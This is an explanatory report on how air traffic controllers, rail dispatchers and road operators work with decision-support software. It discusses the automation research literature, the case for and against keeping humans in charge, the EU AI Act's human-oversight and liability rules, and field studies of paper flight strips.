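# Human operators and decision-support tools in AI-assisted traffic management

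## What traffic operators do and where software assists them

Traffic management is the work of directing vehicles through a shared network so that they stay clear of one another and lose as little time as possible. Its operators work in control rooms and include air traffic controllers, rail signallers and dispatchers, and the staff of road traffic centres. Aircraft and trains depend on them more closely than cars do. Operators watch a stretch of airspace, track or road, anticipate problems and decide how to respond, usually relying on someone else to carry out the decision. A decision-support tool is software that informs, warns or advises an operator who still makes the decision. Some tools do little more than draw a predicted flight path on a radar screen, while others propose a new route for a flight.

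### Two converging aircraft

En-route controllers handle aircraft between airports. Each works in a sector, a block of airspace that flights enter and leave at agreed points. Their first duty is to maintain separation, the minimum distance between aircraft, which is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either margin is enough, so two aircraft may cross at the same spot on the map if they are 1,000 feet apart vertically.

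A conflict is a predicted situation in which two vehicles would come too close or need the same piece of track or airspace. For example, one aircraft may be climbing to its cruising level when another is about to cross its path higher up. If the climb continues, neither vertical nor horizontal separation is certain. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses a case of this kind to show what NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, teaches its trainees. The controller can stop the lower aircraft's climb 1,000 feet beneath the other, or turn the higher aircraft to pass behind so that the lower one can keep climbing. Either instruction is a clearance, which the controller normally gives by voice over the radio.

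NATS trainees learn to prefer solutions that stay safe if the controller says nothing more, such as the capped climb. A climb through the other aircraft's level with a turn to follow is safe only if the controller remembers the turn and the radio is free at that moment. Meanwhile, the controller has to deliver each flight to the next sector at the point and level the two sectors agreed, keep it inside the boundary until then, and answer every other pilot on the frequency.

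A traffic flow manager oversees the same airspace but plans hours ahead instead of keeping individual aircraft apart. The job is to balance demand against capacity so that no controller receives more flights than one person can handle. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, has used a tool called iFMP for this since 2016 at its Maastricht centre, which controls one of Europe's busiest areas of upper airspace. The tool predicts traffic up to six hours ahead, according to a EUROCONTROL release on Publicnow (2024). It also helps staff configure sectors, which means splitting a busy one between two teams or merging two quiet ones. Karlsruhe, the German counterpart, adopted iFMP mainly to even out controllers' workload, according to DFS's *iFMP, a key decision-making tool of EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC becomes operational* (2023).

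Some centres lack such help. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues draw on work with the air navigation provider NAV Portugal to describe supervisors who split and merge sectors on their own judgement. These supervisors have no integrated tool, and their information is scattered over several platforms.

### A late train

A rail dispatcher works against a timetable. Suppose an intercity train is running eleven minutes late and will reach a junction just as a freight train needs to cross it. Both need the same piece of track, so this too is a conflict. However, interlocking, the signalling logic that blocks two incompatible routes from being open at once, normally keeps the trains from colliding, so the dispatcher's decision mostly affects delay.

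Mussi and colleagues, working with partners from the Swiss and German railways, explain that a dispatcher can change a train's speed, path or platform, but each change can cause other problems. Holding a freight train to let an intercity pass may block the train behind it. Changing a train's platform makes passengers move, and the new platform may already be assigned to another train. In a dense network, one local decision can affect the whole flow of traffic for some time, so clearing a junction may only move the problem elsewhere. After an accident or a technical failure, the dispatcher has to decide within minutes. A temporary obstruction may allow anything from minutes to a few hours.

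### A crash on the motorway

Road operators act on the traffic as a whole through signs, speed limits, lane closures and control of the junctions. They cannot tell an individual driver to slow down, and have no equivalent of an air traffic controller's clearance. In *User requirements and scenario definition*, Canudas de Wit, Bellicot and colleagues (2014) divided the job into seven steps after observing the control room for the southern ring road of Grenoble, in France.

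An operator is notified of a crash by phone, radio or automatic detector, checks that the source is credible and opens a log. The operator then determines the type of incident, its location and its likely effect on traffic, and starts a response. This may include changing the overhead signs to close a lane, restricting access to the road and calling for paramedics or a recovery vehicle. The operator watches whether drivers obey the signs and closes the log once the road is clear.

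In practice the steps overlap. In four of the six recorded sessions, operators searched the camera images to find the incident. In the other two, they started from the map, guessed the most likely location and picked a camera to confirm it. Eye-tracking showed that operators gave most of their attention to the incident form and the map, and somewhat less to the camera feed. They might have to radio someone at the scene to find out the state of the road surface.

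The evidence is limited to five operators dealing with a broken-down lorry, a broken-down motorcycle and a simulated object in the road. The observers recorded no crashes, because they would have had to leave the room if one had happened. Operators probably follow the same steps in a serious accident, but the pace and the number of simultaneous calls may differ.

### Four decision stages

The equipment in these rooms differs a great deal, but every operator gathers information, interprets it, chooses an action and carries it out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) described these four stages in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far.

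| Stage | En-route controller | Rail dispatcher | Road operator | What a tool can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Watches radar and flight data, listens to pilots | Follows train positions, delays and reports of defects | Takes calls, watches cameras and the road map | Bring data together, fade out irrelevant vehicles, detect an incident |
| Interpreting it | Judges whether two flights will lose separation | Works out which trains will need the same track and how far a delay will spread | Establishes the type, place and likely effect of an incident | Predict paths, delays or queues; flag a conflict |
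| Choosing an action | Picks a climb, a turn or a change of speed | Decides which train waits, or finds another path or platform | Picks signs, closures and the help to send | Show the safe options, rank them, or recommend one |
| Carrying it out | Gives the clearance and checks that the pilot follows it | Has the new route set and informs those affected | Switches the signs, restricts access, calls the services | Transmit the instruction or set the route or sign, with or without approval |

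The level of automation is how much of a given stage the machine does, from none of it to acting without an operator's approval. Designers set it separately for each stage. A conflict detector may do nearly all of the interpreting, by comparing every pair of predicted flight paths, and none of the choosing. The Grenoble control room of 2014 was nearly the opposite. Operators found most incidents by eye, and the software then suggested a response. A single automation rating for each room would hide this difference between stages, which more detailed schemes for dividing work between people and machines build on.

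Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work rather than simply replacing it. A controller with a conflict detector no longer has to find every conflict unaided, but must now judge whether each warning deserves attention.

### The kinds of software involved

The simplest tools follow fixed rules written in advance. In Grenoble, the software linked each type of incident to a list of possible responses. Rules can also handle harder problems. Hawk is an experimental program from Project Bluebird, a research partnership of NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Carvell and colleagues describe how its developers interviewed controllers and instructors and turned the answers into a decision tree. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and the time they spend below cruising level. Anyone can read and check such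 rules, but they cover only the situations their writers foresaw.

In optimisation, the designers state a goal and constraints, and the program searches for a plan that meets them. Falcon, also from Project Bluebird, describes each flight as a series of waypoints and levels, then varies them repeatedly in search of a safe, efficient plan that delivers every aircraft to its exit. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) reports another search method, which finds a conflict-free path through a Dutch sector in 3.69 milliseconds on average. At that speed a controller could try out one idea after another and see each result at once, although the researchers have not yet tested the method with controllers.

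A third approach is to train a model on past traffic or past decisions, so it can pick up patterns nobody wrote down. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes a simulator trial in which eight experienced controllers worked with advisories (specific recommended actions) from a model trained on real controllers' behaviour. The drawback is that it is hard to inspect why a trained model produces a given output. Zou and colleagues think machine learning is still far from ready for operational air traffic control, citing trust and certification as obstacles. Their judgement is about keeping aircraft apart, which has to meet a higher standard than planning.

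Language models, which process and produce ordinary text, have so far served mostly as intermediaries. *ALI, the Air-traffic-control Language Interface* (Berro, Stefani and Christensen, 2026) describes a prototype from the German Aerospace Center that places a language model between the controller and a conflict resolution tool, so that the controller can write in plain language how to solve an upcoming conflict.

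### What tools in daily use cover now

In air traffic control, tools in daily use are strongest at gathering and interpreting information. A typical example is medium-term conflict detection. According to SESAR JU, the European air traffic research partnership, this tool shades out flights that meet preset criteria and predicts aircraft's future positions, so the controller can give more attention to solving conflicts. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that control "remains a manual task" and that tools flag conflicts and predict paths without suggesting what to do.

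In March 2024, controllers at Maastricht received the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display (LORD). TU Delft (2024), the Dutch university where the underlying research took place, reports that the centre's earlier software identified possible conflicts but left the controller to think of a solution, while LORD shows the whole range of safe and unsafe actions. According to Zou and colleagues, the principle is to start from the selected aircraft's current speed and direction and mark the surrounding headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The controller then chooses from the rest.

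LORD helps controllers choose an action but does not issue an advisory. The NATS statement is correct if "suggesting" means naming a particular turn or climb to solve a conflict, but wrong if it means that no working tool helps a controller find the solution. Both descriptions of LORD come from Delft, and Clark Borst, one of its originators, co-wrote the 2026 paper. The descriptions are good evidence of what the display does but weaker evidence of how much it helps.

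Maastricht plans for ARGOS to propose the best solutions and to carry some out by itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic, according to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*. In January 2026 ARGOS was still a prototype. So was ASTRA, which predicts areas of complex traffic up to an hour ahead and proposes clearances to relieve them. *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction* (Gauci, Koopman and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ASTRA in simulations with flow managers, controllers and supervisors. Flow managers in the United States already receive recommendations in their daily work from the Federal Aviation Administration's SMART system, which went nationwide on 10 November 2026, according to iAfrica's *FAA's New AI Air Traffic Tool Faces Scrutiny After US Ground Stop*.

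Many rail signalling centres have long used automatic route setting, which sets points and signals for trains from the timetable. This automates the kind of routine action that air traffic controllers still perform by voice. Mussi and colleagues describe two designs for re-planning after a disruption, an assistant that explores alternatives together with the dispatcher and a system that decides and acts under supervision, but they present both as options that railways are still exploring.

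There is little research on how dispatchers would work with such systems. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, examined 25 recent studies in depth, of which two were on railways and only one was on air traffic control. Air traffic control has a large literature, so their search terms, which included "control room", probably missed relevant work in both fields.

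In road traffic, the Grenoble software was already helping operators choose a response in 2014. When an operator filled in the incident log, it suggested a response for that type of incident, and the operator could accept it or select another. This is a single control room more than a decade ago, so it does not show how common such prompts are. But when the options are few, even simple software can recommend one. Grenoble's operators chose sign messages from a pre-defined set and needed the agencies' approval for anything new, whereas an air traffic controller with two converging aircraft has a continuous range of possible headings and speeds.

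## Why human operators remain in charge

In 1951 a committee under the American psychologist Paul Fitts advised the US authorities on how to divide air traffic control between people and machines. Its report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, contains a comparison that engineers still call the Fitts list. The committee judged people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information long-term, reasoning from particular cases to a general rule, and exercising judgement. It judged machines better at responding quickly and precisely, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

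The list implies that each task should go to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. One weakness is that the committee, as it acknowledged, was comparing people with the machines of 1951. Databases now hold far more than any controller can remember, and software recognises many patterns better than people do. Whether people are still better at improvising, generalising from cases and exercising judgement is disputed, and AI is advancing quickly in all three. If the only reason for keeping operators is that they are more able, that reason holds only while they remain more able than the machines.

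In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan thought that comparing people with machines was misleading even when the comparison was accurate. To make the comparison, an engineer has to describe the person's work in the terms used for machines, and once that description is complete, somebody can build a machine to match it. Jordan preferred to ask how people and machines could complement each other. Sidney Dekker and David Woods added in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002) that lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" (the MABA-MABA of the title) overlook the new work that automation creates.

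The list also covers only ability. It leaves out who is responsible for a collision and who may decide that one airline's passengers wait so that another's can land. Several of the best reasons for keeping operators concern such questions of responsibility and authority.

### The work that automation leaves behind

Fitts's committee urged great caution about assuming that a person could watch a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge developed this concern into a full argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

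In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable. They automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator with the rest, which are likely to be the hardest. The operator also gets two new jobs, watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

People are poor at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. When a machine weighs many variables quickly, the operator also cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

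Taking over is harder still because skills fade without use. An operator who has been running a process also has an up-to-date picture of it. Bainbridge described plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture, but someone responding to an alarm has to act at once. Operators also need more than ordinary skill because they take over when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which almost never need an operator to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. Researchers now call this loss of awareness and skill the out-of-the-loop problem.

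Bainbridge drew mainly on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Her argument fits railways with automatic route setting fairly well, because signallers step in mostly when the timetable breaks down. In road traffic, adaptive signals have adjusted their timings for decades, so operators get little practice at setting them by hand, but they still handle incidents regularly. En-route air traffic controllers still give clearances all day, so for them the argument is mostly a prediction about future tools.

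The argument counts against systems in which the software does nearly everything but the safety case depends on an operator who rarely acts. It is not by itself a reason to keep people in charge, because a designer can either leave operators enough real work to stay in practice or make the system safe without them.

### The case for replacing operators

There are not enough operators. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, former US controller Dave Riley told NPR that a long-standing staff shortage forces many controllers into mandatory overtime and gruelling schedules. Intertraffic's *Can AI fix traffic jams?* reports that practitioners in road traffic also hope AI will ease skill shortages. A fair comparison therefore measures the machine against the people actually on shift, some of them tired, rather than against a rested expert.

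Operators also make fatal mistakes. On the night of 1 July 2002, a controller working alone in Zurich noticed late that a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were converging near Überlingen in southern Germany, and told the Tupolev to descend. The onboard collision avoidance devices then signalled the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's followed the device, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. If both crews had followed the devices, the aircraft would probably have missed each other. In February 2016, a German dispatcher at Bad Aibling, distracted by a game on his phone, used a special signal that let two trains onto the same single track, and twelve people died.

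Software does not get tired or bored, so it performs the same at any hour. A correction made once reaches every control position. Testers can run the same version through thousands of simulated emergencies, far more than a human trainee could complete. Software might also raise capacity, since planners limit the traffic in a sector to what its controllers can handle.

Adding a person to a good machine may make the result worse. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Where the AI alone beat the people alone, combining them tended to lower performance. If the same holds in a control room, letting operators overrule the software would start to cause deaths once the software became the better controller.

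AI is developing quickly, and control room systems stay in service for many years, so a design based on what AI cannot do today may be outdated while the equipment is still fairly new. NATS and its partners are already testing AI agents on simulated traffic, and the Maastricht control centre plans to let software handle some simple flights by itself.

The case for automation is strong for narrow tasks with a clear measure of success. It is weaker for the whole job, partly because accident reports record the errors operators made but not the conflicts they caught, so they can't be used to calculate error rates for operators or automation. German investigators of the Überlingen collision also found that management had tolerated one-person night shifts, and that technicians had taken part of the warning system and the main phone lines out of normal service that night. Better staffing would have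 addressed this as well as automation would. The pooled experiments included tasks such as spotting fake reviews and diagnosing illness, which differ considerably from hours of continuous traffic control. Automation's consistency also has a drawback, since a fault in shared software can appear in every centre at the same time.

Still, engineers have already taken some decisions away from operators where a machine was faster or more dependable. International rules now direct pilots to follow the collision avoidance device even when it contradicts a controller's instruction, and a railway interlocking prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes.

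### Reasons that better AI could remove

Supporters of human control usually cite unforeseen situations first. *Why traffic management will always need humans*, an article from the trade event organiser Intertraffic, gives examples such as a burst water main during the school run, an overturned trailer full of pigs, and a power cut that knocks out dozens of signals. The article offers no data, and most of its examples are unusual combinations of familiar problems, which software might learn to handle.

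On 11 September 2001 the FAA ordered all aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport, an order nobody had given before. Directed by air traffic controllers, about 4,500 aircraft landed without incident, according to the 9/11 Commission's report (2004). The software of the time could not have organised that. A rule-based program handles only the situations its programmers anticipated, and a model trained on ordinary traffic might do badly on such a day. These are limits of particular methods, though, and a more general AI might reason through a new situation as people do.

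Proving that an AI system can handle unforeseen events is harder than building one that can, because nobody can write a test for an event they haven't imagined. Tests can't prove this about people either, but human operators have a record of handling real emergencies over decades, and an AI system starts with none. Better AI could remove this reason for keeping humans in charge, though probably only some time after it can handle such events, because a record of rare events builds up slowly.

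Traffic management involves negotiation, though not all of it needs a human. A pilot may refuse a turn because of a thunderstorm and ask for another, a dispatcher needs the train driver's account of a defect, and a road operator has to agree with the police when to reopen a lane. Neighbouring air traffic centres in Europe already exchange routine handovers electronically, and language models can take part in ordinary conversation. But Intertraffic points out that trust between agencies grows over months and years of working together, and that trust matters most when someone asks for a favour or a compromise. Before agreeing to open a closed road early, a police commander wants to know who is asking and whether that person can commit the road authority. Better AI could handle much of the conversation, but the authority to make commitments comes from the organisation.

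Operators also serve as the backup when systems fail, and rail, road and air traffic differ greatly in how urgently they need one. A railway can hold trains at red signals until someone restores the system. When traffic lights go dark, drivers can often get through the junction by giving way to each other, though this is slower and riskier. Aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait, so air traffic has the greatest need for an operator who can take over at once.

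The need for a backup is a weaker argument for human control than it first appears, and automation could weaken it further. Bainbridge's objection applies most strongly to this argument. If a future tool lets a sector hold twice as many aircraft as a controller could manage unaided, the controller can no longer serve as a backup, however well trained. The centre would then need a second, independent system, or a way to reduce the traffic before anyone takes over. More reliable software would fail less often, but operators would then have less practice at handling failures.

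### Reasons that would remain

Traffic operators constantly weigh conflicting goals. Holding a freight train spares intercity passengers a delay but makes someone's delivery late. Diverting motorway traffic through a town shortens a queue but sends lorries past a school. An optimiser can calculate each option's effects, perhaps much better than a person can, but it must be given a figure for how many minutes of a lorry driver's time equal one minute of an ambulance's. Better calculation cannot provide that figure, because people disagree about it and the public has a claim to a say in it.

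An operator need not settle every case. A road authority can decide in advance that buses get priority at a junction, and a railway can publish a rule on which trains wait. The software then applies the rule, and may do so more consistently than operators on different shifts. The argument therefore supports making people responsible for the priorities, and relying on an operator's judgement only where the rules conflict or do not cover the case. Such cases are common during serious disruption. Intertraffic observes that experienced road operators know which residential streets cannot take diverted traffic and which routes are politically sensitive. Some of that knowledge could go into a database, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

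Public acceptance is another reason to keep humans in charge, and it depends on what people believe about the machine as well as on what it can do. When the FAA chose three major airports in the Washington area for the first trial of SMART, its $875 million tool for traffic flow managers, Congressman Don Beyer objected that the agency was using his constituents as "guinea pigs". Phillip Buckendorf, head of the company that builds SMART, responded by telling NPR, in the KUNR story, that the tool is not about automating air traffic control and that the machine never makes a decision. The exchange shows that the supplier saw human decision-making as a selling point, though one politician and one supplier are not a measure of public opinion.

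Public acceptance of automation can change, and rail is the clearest example. The Lille metro has run without drivers since 1983, and passengers in many cities now routinely board driverless trains. Those systems run on closed tracks and have staffed control rooms, so they are weak evidence about a railway or an airspace with no operators at all. They do suggest that a long record of safe operation persuades people more than argument does. Better AI would help build such a record but could not guarantee public acceptance.

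Operators' trust in a tool also matters, because they can ignore one they distrust. Riley called SMART "a step in the right direction" but no cure for the staffing problem, and thought the FAA was overstating its effect on passengers. His is only one view, but it shows that a controller can welcome a tool and still reject the claims made for it. When centres are short of staff, automation threatens fewer jobs than it would in a surplus, but fewer experienced people are available to test it.

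### What the law requires

Much of the law assumes a human operator without explicitly requiring one. European aviation law, for example, requires air traffic controllers to hold a licence and a medical certificate, conditions that make sense only for a person. Few rules are written for an air navigation provider that wants to run a sector without a controller.

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires human oversight, but only of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to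 rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 allows a program to change traffic lights on its own, provided that someone can monitor it, overrule it and shut it down. It does not require a person to approve each action, so the duty is weaker than the promise that "a human decides". The requirement to stop in a safe state would be much easier to meet on a road or railway than in the air, because aircraft are still flying after the software is switched off.

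Annex III of the Act lists AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic as high-risk, because a failure could endanger many people and disrupt ordinary life. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include in this category AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, and systems that recognise road users and give some of them priority at a junction. They also include a live translation tool if control centre staff need it to talk to drivers, although it doesn't direct traffic. They exclude an analytics platform that studies traffic flow but triggers no changes.

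The draft also limits the Annex III duties to cases where a national government has identified the road authority or system operator as a critical entity, meaning a body whose services society cannot do without. Two cities using identical signal software could therefore have different obligations.

The draft gives no road example of the most common kind of decision support, a tool that recommends a response plan (a prepared set of signs, signal timings and diversions) and waits for the operator's approval. The closest examples are for electricity grids. A tool that warns the grid control centre of a likely outage is not high-risk, since it only adds to the operator's options, but one that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown is high-risk. A supplier of road software could use these examples to conclude either that its tool is high-risk or that it is not.

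Oddly, having an operator decide whether to act on a tool's recommendations may help to keep the tool out of the high-risk class, and so exempt it from the duty to make human oversight effective. The Act would then regulate automatic systems but leave advisory ones, where automation bias is a particular danger, to the supplier's judgement.

The law has changed since that draft, which was published on 19 May 2026 and open for consultation until 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July with a revised definition of a safety component. The definition excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of assistance, efficiency or convenience, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its supplier calls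 it. A tool that wrongly recommended reopening a lane with workers still in it might well qualify. The wording leaves open how much to allow for the chance that an operator would notice the error.

Most of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to civil aviation, because the Act lists it in Section B of Annex I, which covers products that have their own safety law. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The 2026 amendment extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the change as narrow and notes that aviation keeps its own authorities and approval procedures. The human oversight requirement in Article 14 will therefore apply to air traffic controllers' tools only as written into aviation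 rules.

Railway products are also in Section B, with a similar obligation to take the requirements into account. The Act's oversight duty may not apply to a dispatcher's planning software, because Annex III mentions road traffic but not rail, and software that rearranges a timetable while the interlocking keeps trains apart may not count as a regulated safety component.

No road control room had to comply with Article 14 in December 2026, because the Omnibus had moved the high-risk duties for Annex III systems, including road traffic, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, regardless of when technical standards appear. The 2 August 2028 deadline for high-risk AI in Annex I products matters little here because Article 14 does not apply directly to aviation and rail. The duty to consider the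 Act's requirements when writing aviation and rail rules has applied since 27 July 2026.

A high-risk system already in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly. However, if the system is intended for public authorities, as much road traffic software is, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed. A new system bought in 2028 does not get this extra time.

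The duty may also fall on the wrong people. *Automation bias* is a term from psychology, but over-reliance often comes from the working situation, such as heavy traffic or a display that makes agreeing easier than checking. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. A supplier can warn about over-reliance in the manual, but the control centre decides how many aircraft or cameras one person must watch.

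### Who is liable when the recommendation is wrong

Negligence law, product liability law and criminal law, rather than the AI Act, determine who compensates the victims of an accident. These laws vary from country to country, but the general pattern is clear enough to show an operator's legal position.

If a controller follows an advisory to turn an aircraft and the turn causes a collision, a court hearing a negligence claim would normally ask what a reasonably competent controller would have done with the same display, workload and time. If the advisory looked sound and there were twenty seconds to act, following it may well have been reasonable. If the radar plainly showed another aircraft in the way, the software's advice would not excuse the controller. In most legal systems the employer pays for an employee's negligence at work, and may also be at fault itself for poor training or buying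 an unsuitable tool. In the United States, people harmed by an FAA controller's negligence sue the federal government rather than the controller.

The supplier may also be liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so its maker can owe compensation if a defect causes death, injury or damage to private property, even if the maker was not negligent. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but abandoned it in 2025. A supplier facing a claim would probably reply that its tool only advised and that a trained professional decided. It could use a statement like Buckendorf's description of SMART, "the machine never makes a decision", as a legal defence.

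If the controller instead rejects the wrong advisory and chooses another turn that also ends badly, the flaw in the advisory would matter less, because the court would judge the controller's own choice. Operators are most exposed legally when they reject an advisory that turns out to have been right, because the log will include the safe answer the software offered. Nobody knows at the time whether the advisory is right, so an operator worried about blame has a reason to accept it, since agreeing with an approved tool is easier to defend. This incentive conflicts with the purpose of having a person check the advisory, though it is inferred from how courts assess negligence and is not a finding about how operators behave.

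It is harder to prove that an operator caused an accident on the road than on the railway, where trains follow the routes and signals they are given. Drivers choose their own speed and can ignore a sign, so a victim would have to show that the operator's response plan, and not somebody's driving, caused the crash.

Criminal courts have convicted both operators and managers. A German court sentenced the Bad Aibling dispatcher to three and a half years in prison. After Überlingen, a Swiss court convicted four managers of Skyguide, the air navigation provider, over how it had run the night shift. A bereaved father had killed the controller in 2004, before the trial. The difference is understandable, because the dispatcher had been breaking the rules by playing a game, while the controller had been doing two people's work. Neither operator was following an AI recommendation, and courts have yet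 to show how they would divide the blame if one were.

The best-known name for the main objection to nominal human control is the "moral crumple zone", from Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the person nearest the controls can take the blame in the same way, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even though that person had little real control. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

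Defenders of human responsibility can argue that a named person has a reason to check carefully and gives the public someone to question, but this holds only if the person is able to check. An operator who must approve forty advisories an hour, cannot see the reasons for them and has to explain every refusal to a supervisor is only nominally responsible. According to Gaube and colleagues, a person has genuine power to intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have enough control to carry it out.

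They also spread oversight beyond the person at the screen. In their scheme, some people correct individual outputs as they appear, others look for patterns over weeks and have the system retrained or redesigned, and others enforce the rules. In a traffic centre, this would make the managers who chose the tool and set the staffing responsible for errors that no operator had time to catch. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 such policies and found little evidence that people can do the checking they require. Green proposed that before a public agency adopts a tool, it should have to show that its staff can catch the tool's mistakes.

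## Studying how operators work before designing a tool

How much time an operator has to check a tool's output depends on what else the job demands at that moment, and official procedures don't fully describe the job. Mackay's *Is Paper Safer?* describes French software engineers who used the official rules to model air traffic control as a sequence of separate tasks. But controllers constantly broke the rules to keep traffic safe and moving. One claimed that a work-to-rule strike, in which everyone follows the rules exactly, could cut traffic by half or more. If that is even roughly right, software that enforced the written procedures would greatly reduce capacity.

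Before designing a tool, designers watch operators in the control room, break the job into tasks, interview people about past incidents and hold workshops where operators try out ideas. Each method misses something that another can reveal.

### Paper flight strips

A flight strip is a slip of paper that shows one flight's call sign, aircraft type, speed, level and route. The controller keeps it in a holder on a board beside the radar and writes each new clearance on it. By about 1990 many engineers wanted to move strips onto a screen, because a computer already held most of the printed information.

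Sociologists and computer scientists at Lancaster University examined that idea by watching British controllers at work. They used ethnography, which involves observing people at length in their normal setting and talking with them informally. *From ethnographic record to system design* (Hughes, Randall and Shapiro, 1992) discusses how to turn such field notes into a usable design, which proved difficult. The fieldwork did show that placing a strip by hand made the controller look at that flight and compare it with the others. Sorting electronic strips automatically, as a designer would naturally do, would therefore save effort but remove a check. Bentley, Hughes and colleagues (1992) applied this warning to their own software in *Ethnographically-informed systems design for air traffic control*.

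Mackay later spent four months with one team of controllers at the Paris en-route centre, including nights and weekends. For the first six weeks she only watched and talked with them. She then began filming, and collected almost 50 hours of video as well as notes on more than 100 hours of work. She showed the controllers edited clips to check whether they agreed with her interpretation.

The controllers went through their aircraft one after another, first on the radar and then on the strips, whether they had one aircraft or two dozen. This kept them alert in quiet periods and stopped them from forgetting the other flights while they solved a conflict. They put the strips for conflicting aircraft side by side, slid a strip sideways as a reminder, and sometimes held one in their hand until they had dealt with it.

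Controllers also used strips to show colleagues what was going on. Two controllers usually shared a position, one talking to pilots and the other planning for incoming flights. The planner kept a new strip out of the other controller's sight if the flight could wait, put it at the edge of their view if the flight was more pressing, and put it on top of the board if the flight was urgent. Controllers taking over a position rarely needed more than a minute with the strips and radar before directing traffic.

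Mackay also compared eight control rooms in France and the Netherlands. At two of them, interviewing only her hosts would have misled her about whether controllers still wrote on paper. At Maastricht her host, who was not a controller, said that electronic strips had replaced paper. In two days she saw only one person use them, a student taking a qualification test. The others explained that the electronic strips were useless because they rearranged themselves, as the Lancaster work would have predicted. Every controller there kept a pad of paper. One did not always reread her notes, but found that writing helped her remember what she had decided. At the Amsterdam approach centre the host said that nobody wrote on strips any more, and let Mackay take about 50 used ones. Four-fifths had handwriting on them.

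Observation is weaker evidence on whether controllers need the paper. In 1993 the psychologist O. U. Vortac and colleagues reported a simulation in which controllers could neither write on strips nor move them. The controllers performed no worse and were somewhat better at remembering planned actions. A short simulation may not show what happens on a dull night shift or when a colleague takes over, but the result suggests that controllers can do without some of their habits. Mackay also had a stake in the question, because she proposed keeping paper strips and turning them into a computer interface.

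How strips help a controller also depends on the traffic. Aircraft stayed in a Maastricht sector for two to five minutes, compared with 25 or more in Paris, so Maastricht's controllers had less to plan and remember. In the United States, Durso, Batsakes and colleagues (2004), in *The Use of Flight Progress Strips While Working Live Traffic*, made the first quantitative observations of strip use during real operations. Much of this use was similar across situations, but some uses varied with altitude, staffing and how the team cooperated. *Real-Time Use of Paper in Air Traffic Control Towers*, a study of ten American towers, reports that the marks and the reasons for them differed between positions in the same tower. A single electronic replacement could therefore suit one position but not another. Paper has lasted longer than the engineers expected. Domogala (2024), in *Back to the Future*,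 found a supplier still selling strips at that year's Airspace World exhibition in Geneva.

### Overhearing on the railway

In a well-known field study from the same period, Christian Heath and Paul Luff observed control rooms on the London Underground, where a line controller regulated the trains and an assistant nearby made announcements to passengers. When the assistant overheard the controller speaking to a driver about a delay, the assistant began warning passengers without being asked. Mackay noticed the same habit in Paris, where planning controllers worded their phone calls partly for the colleague beside them.

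Emilie Roth, Nicolas Malsch and Jordan Multer reported in 2001 that US train dispatchers listened to radio calls meant for other people, which gave them early signs of trouble. Digital messages that reach only their addressees would be quieter and more precise, but dispatchers would lose that warning. A list of dispatchers' official tasks would probably not include listening to other people's calls.

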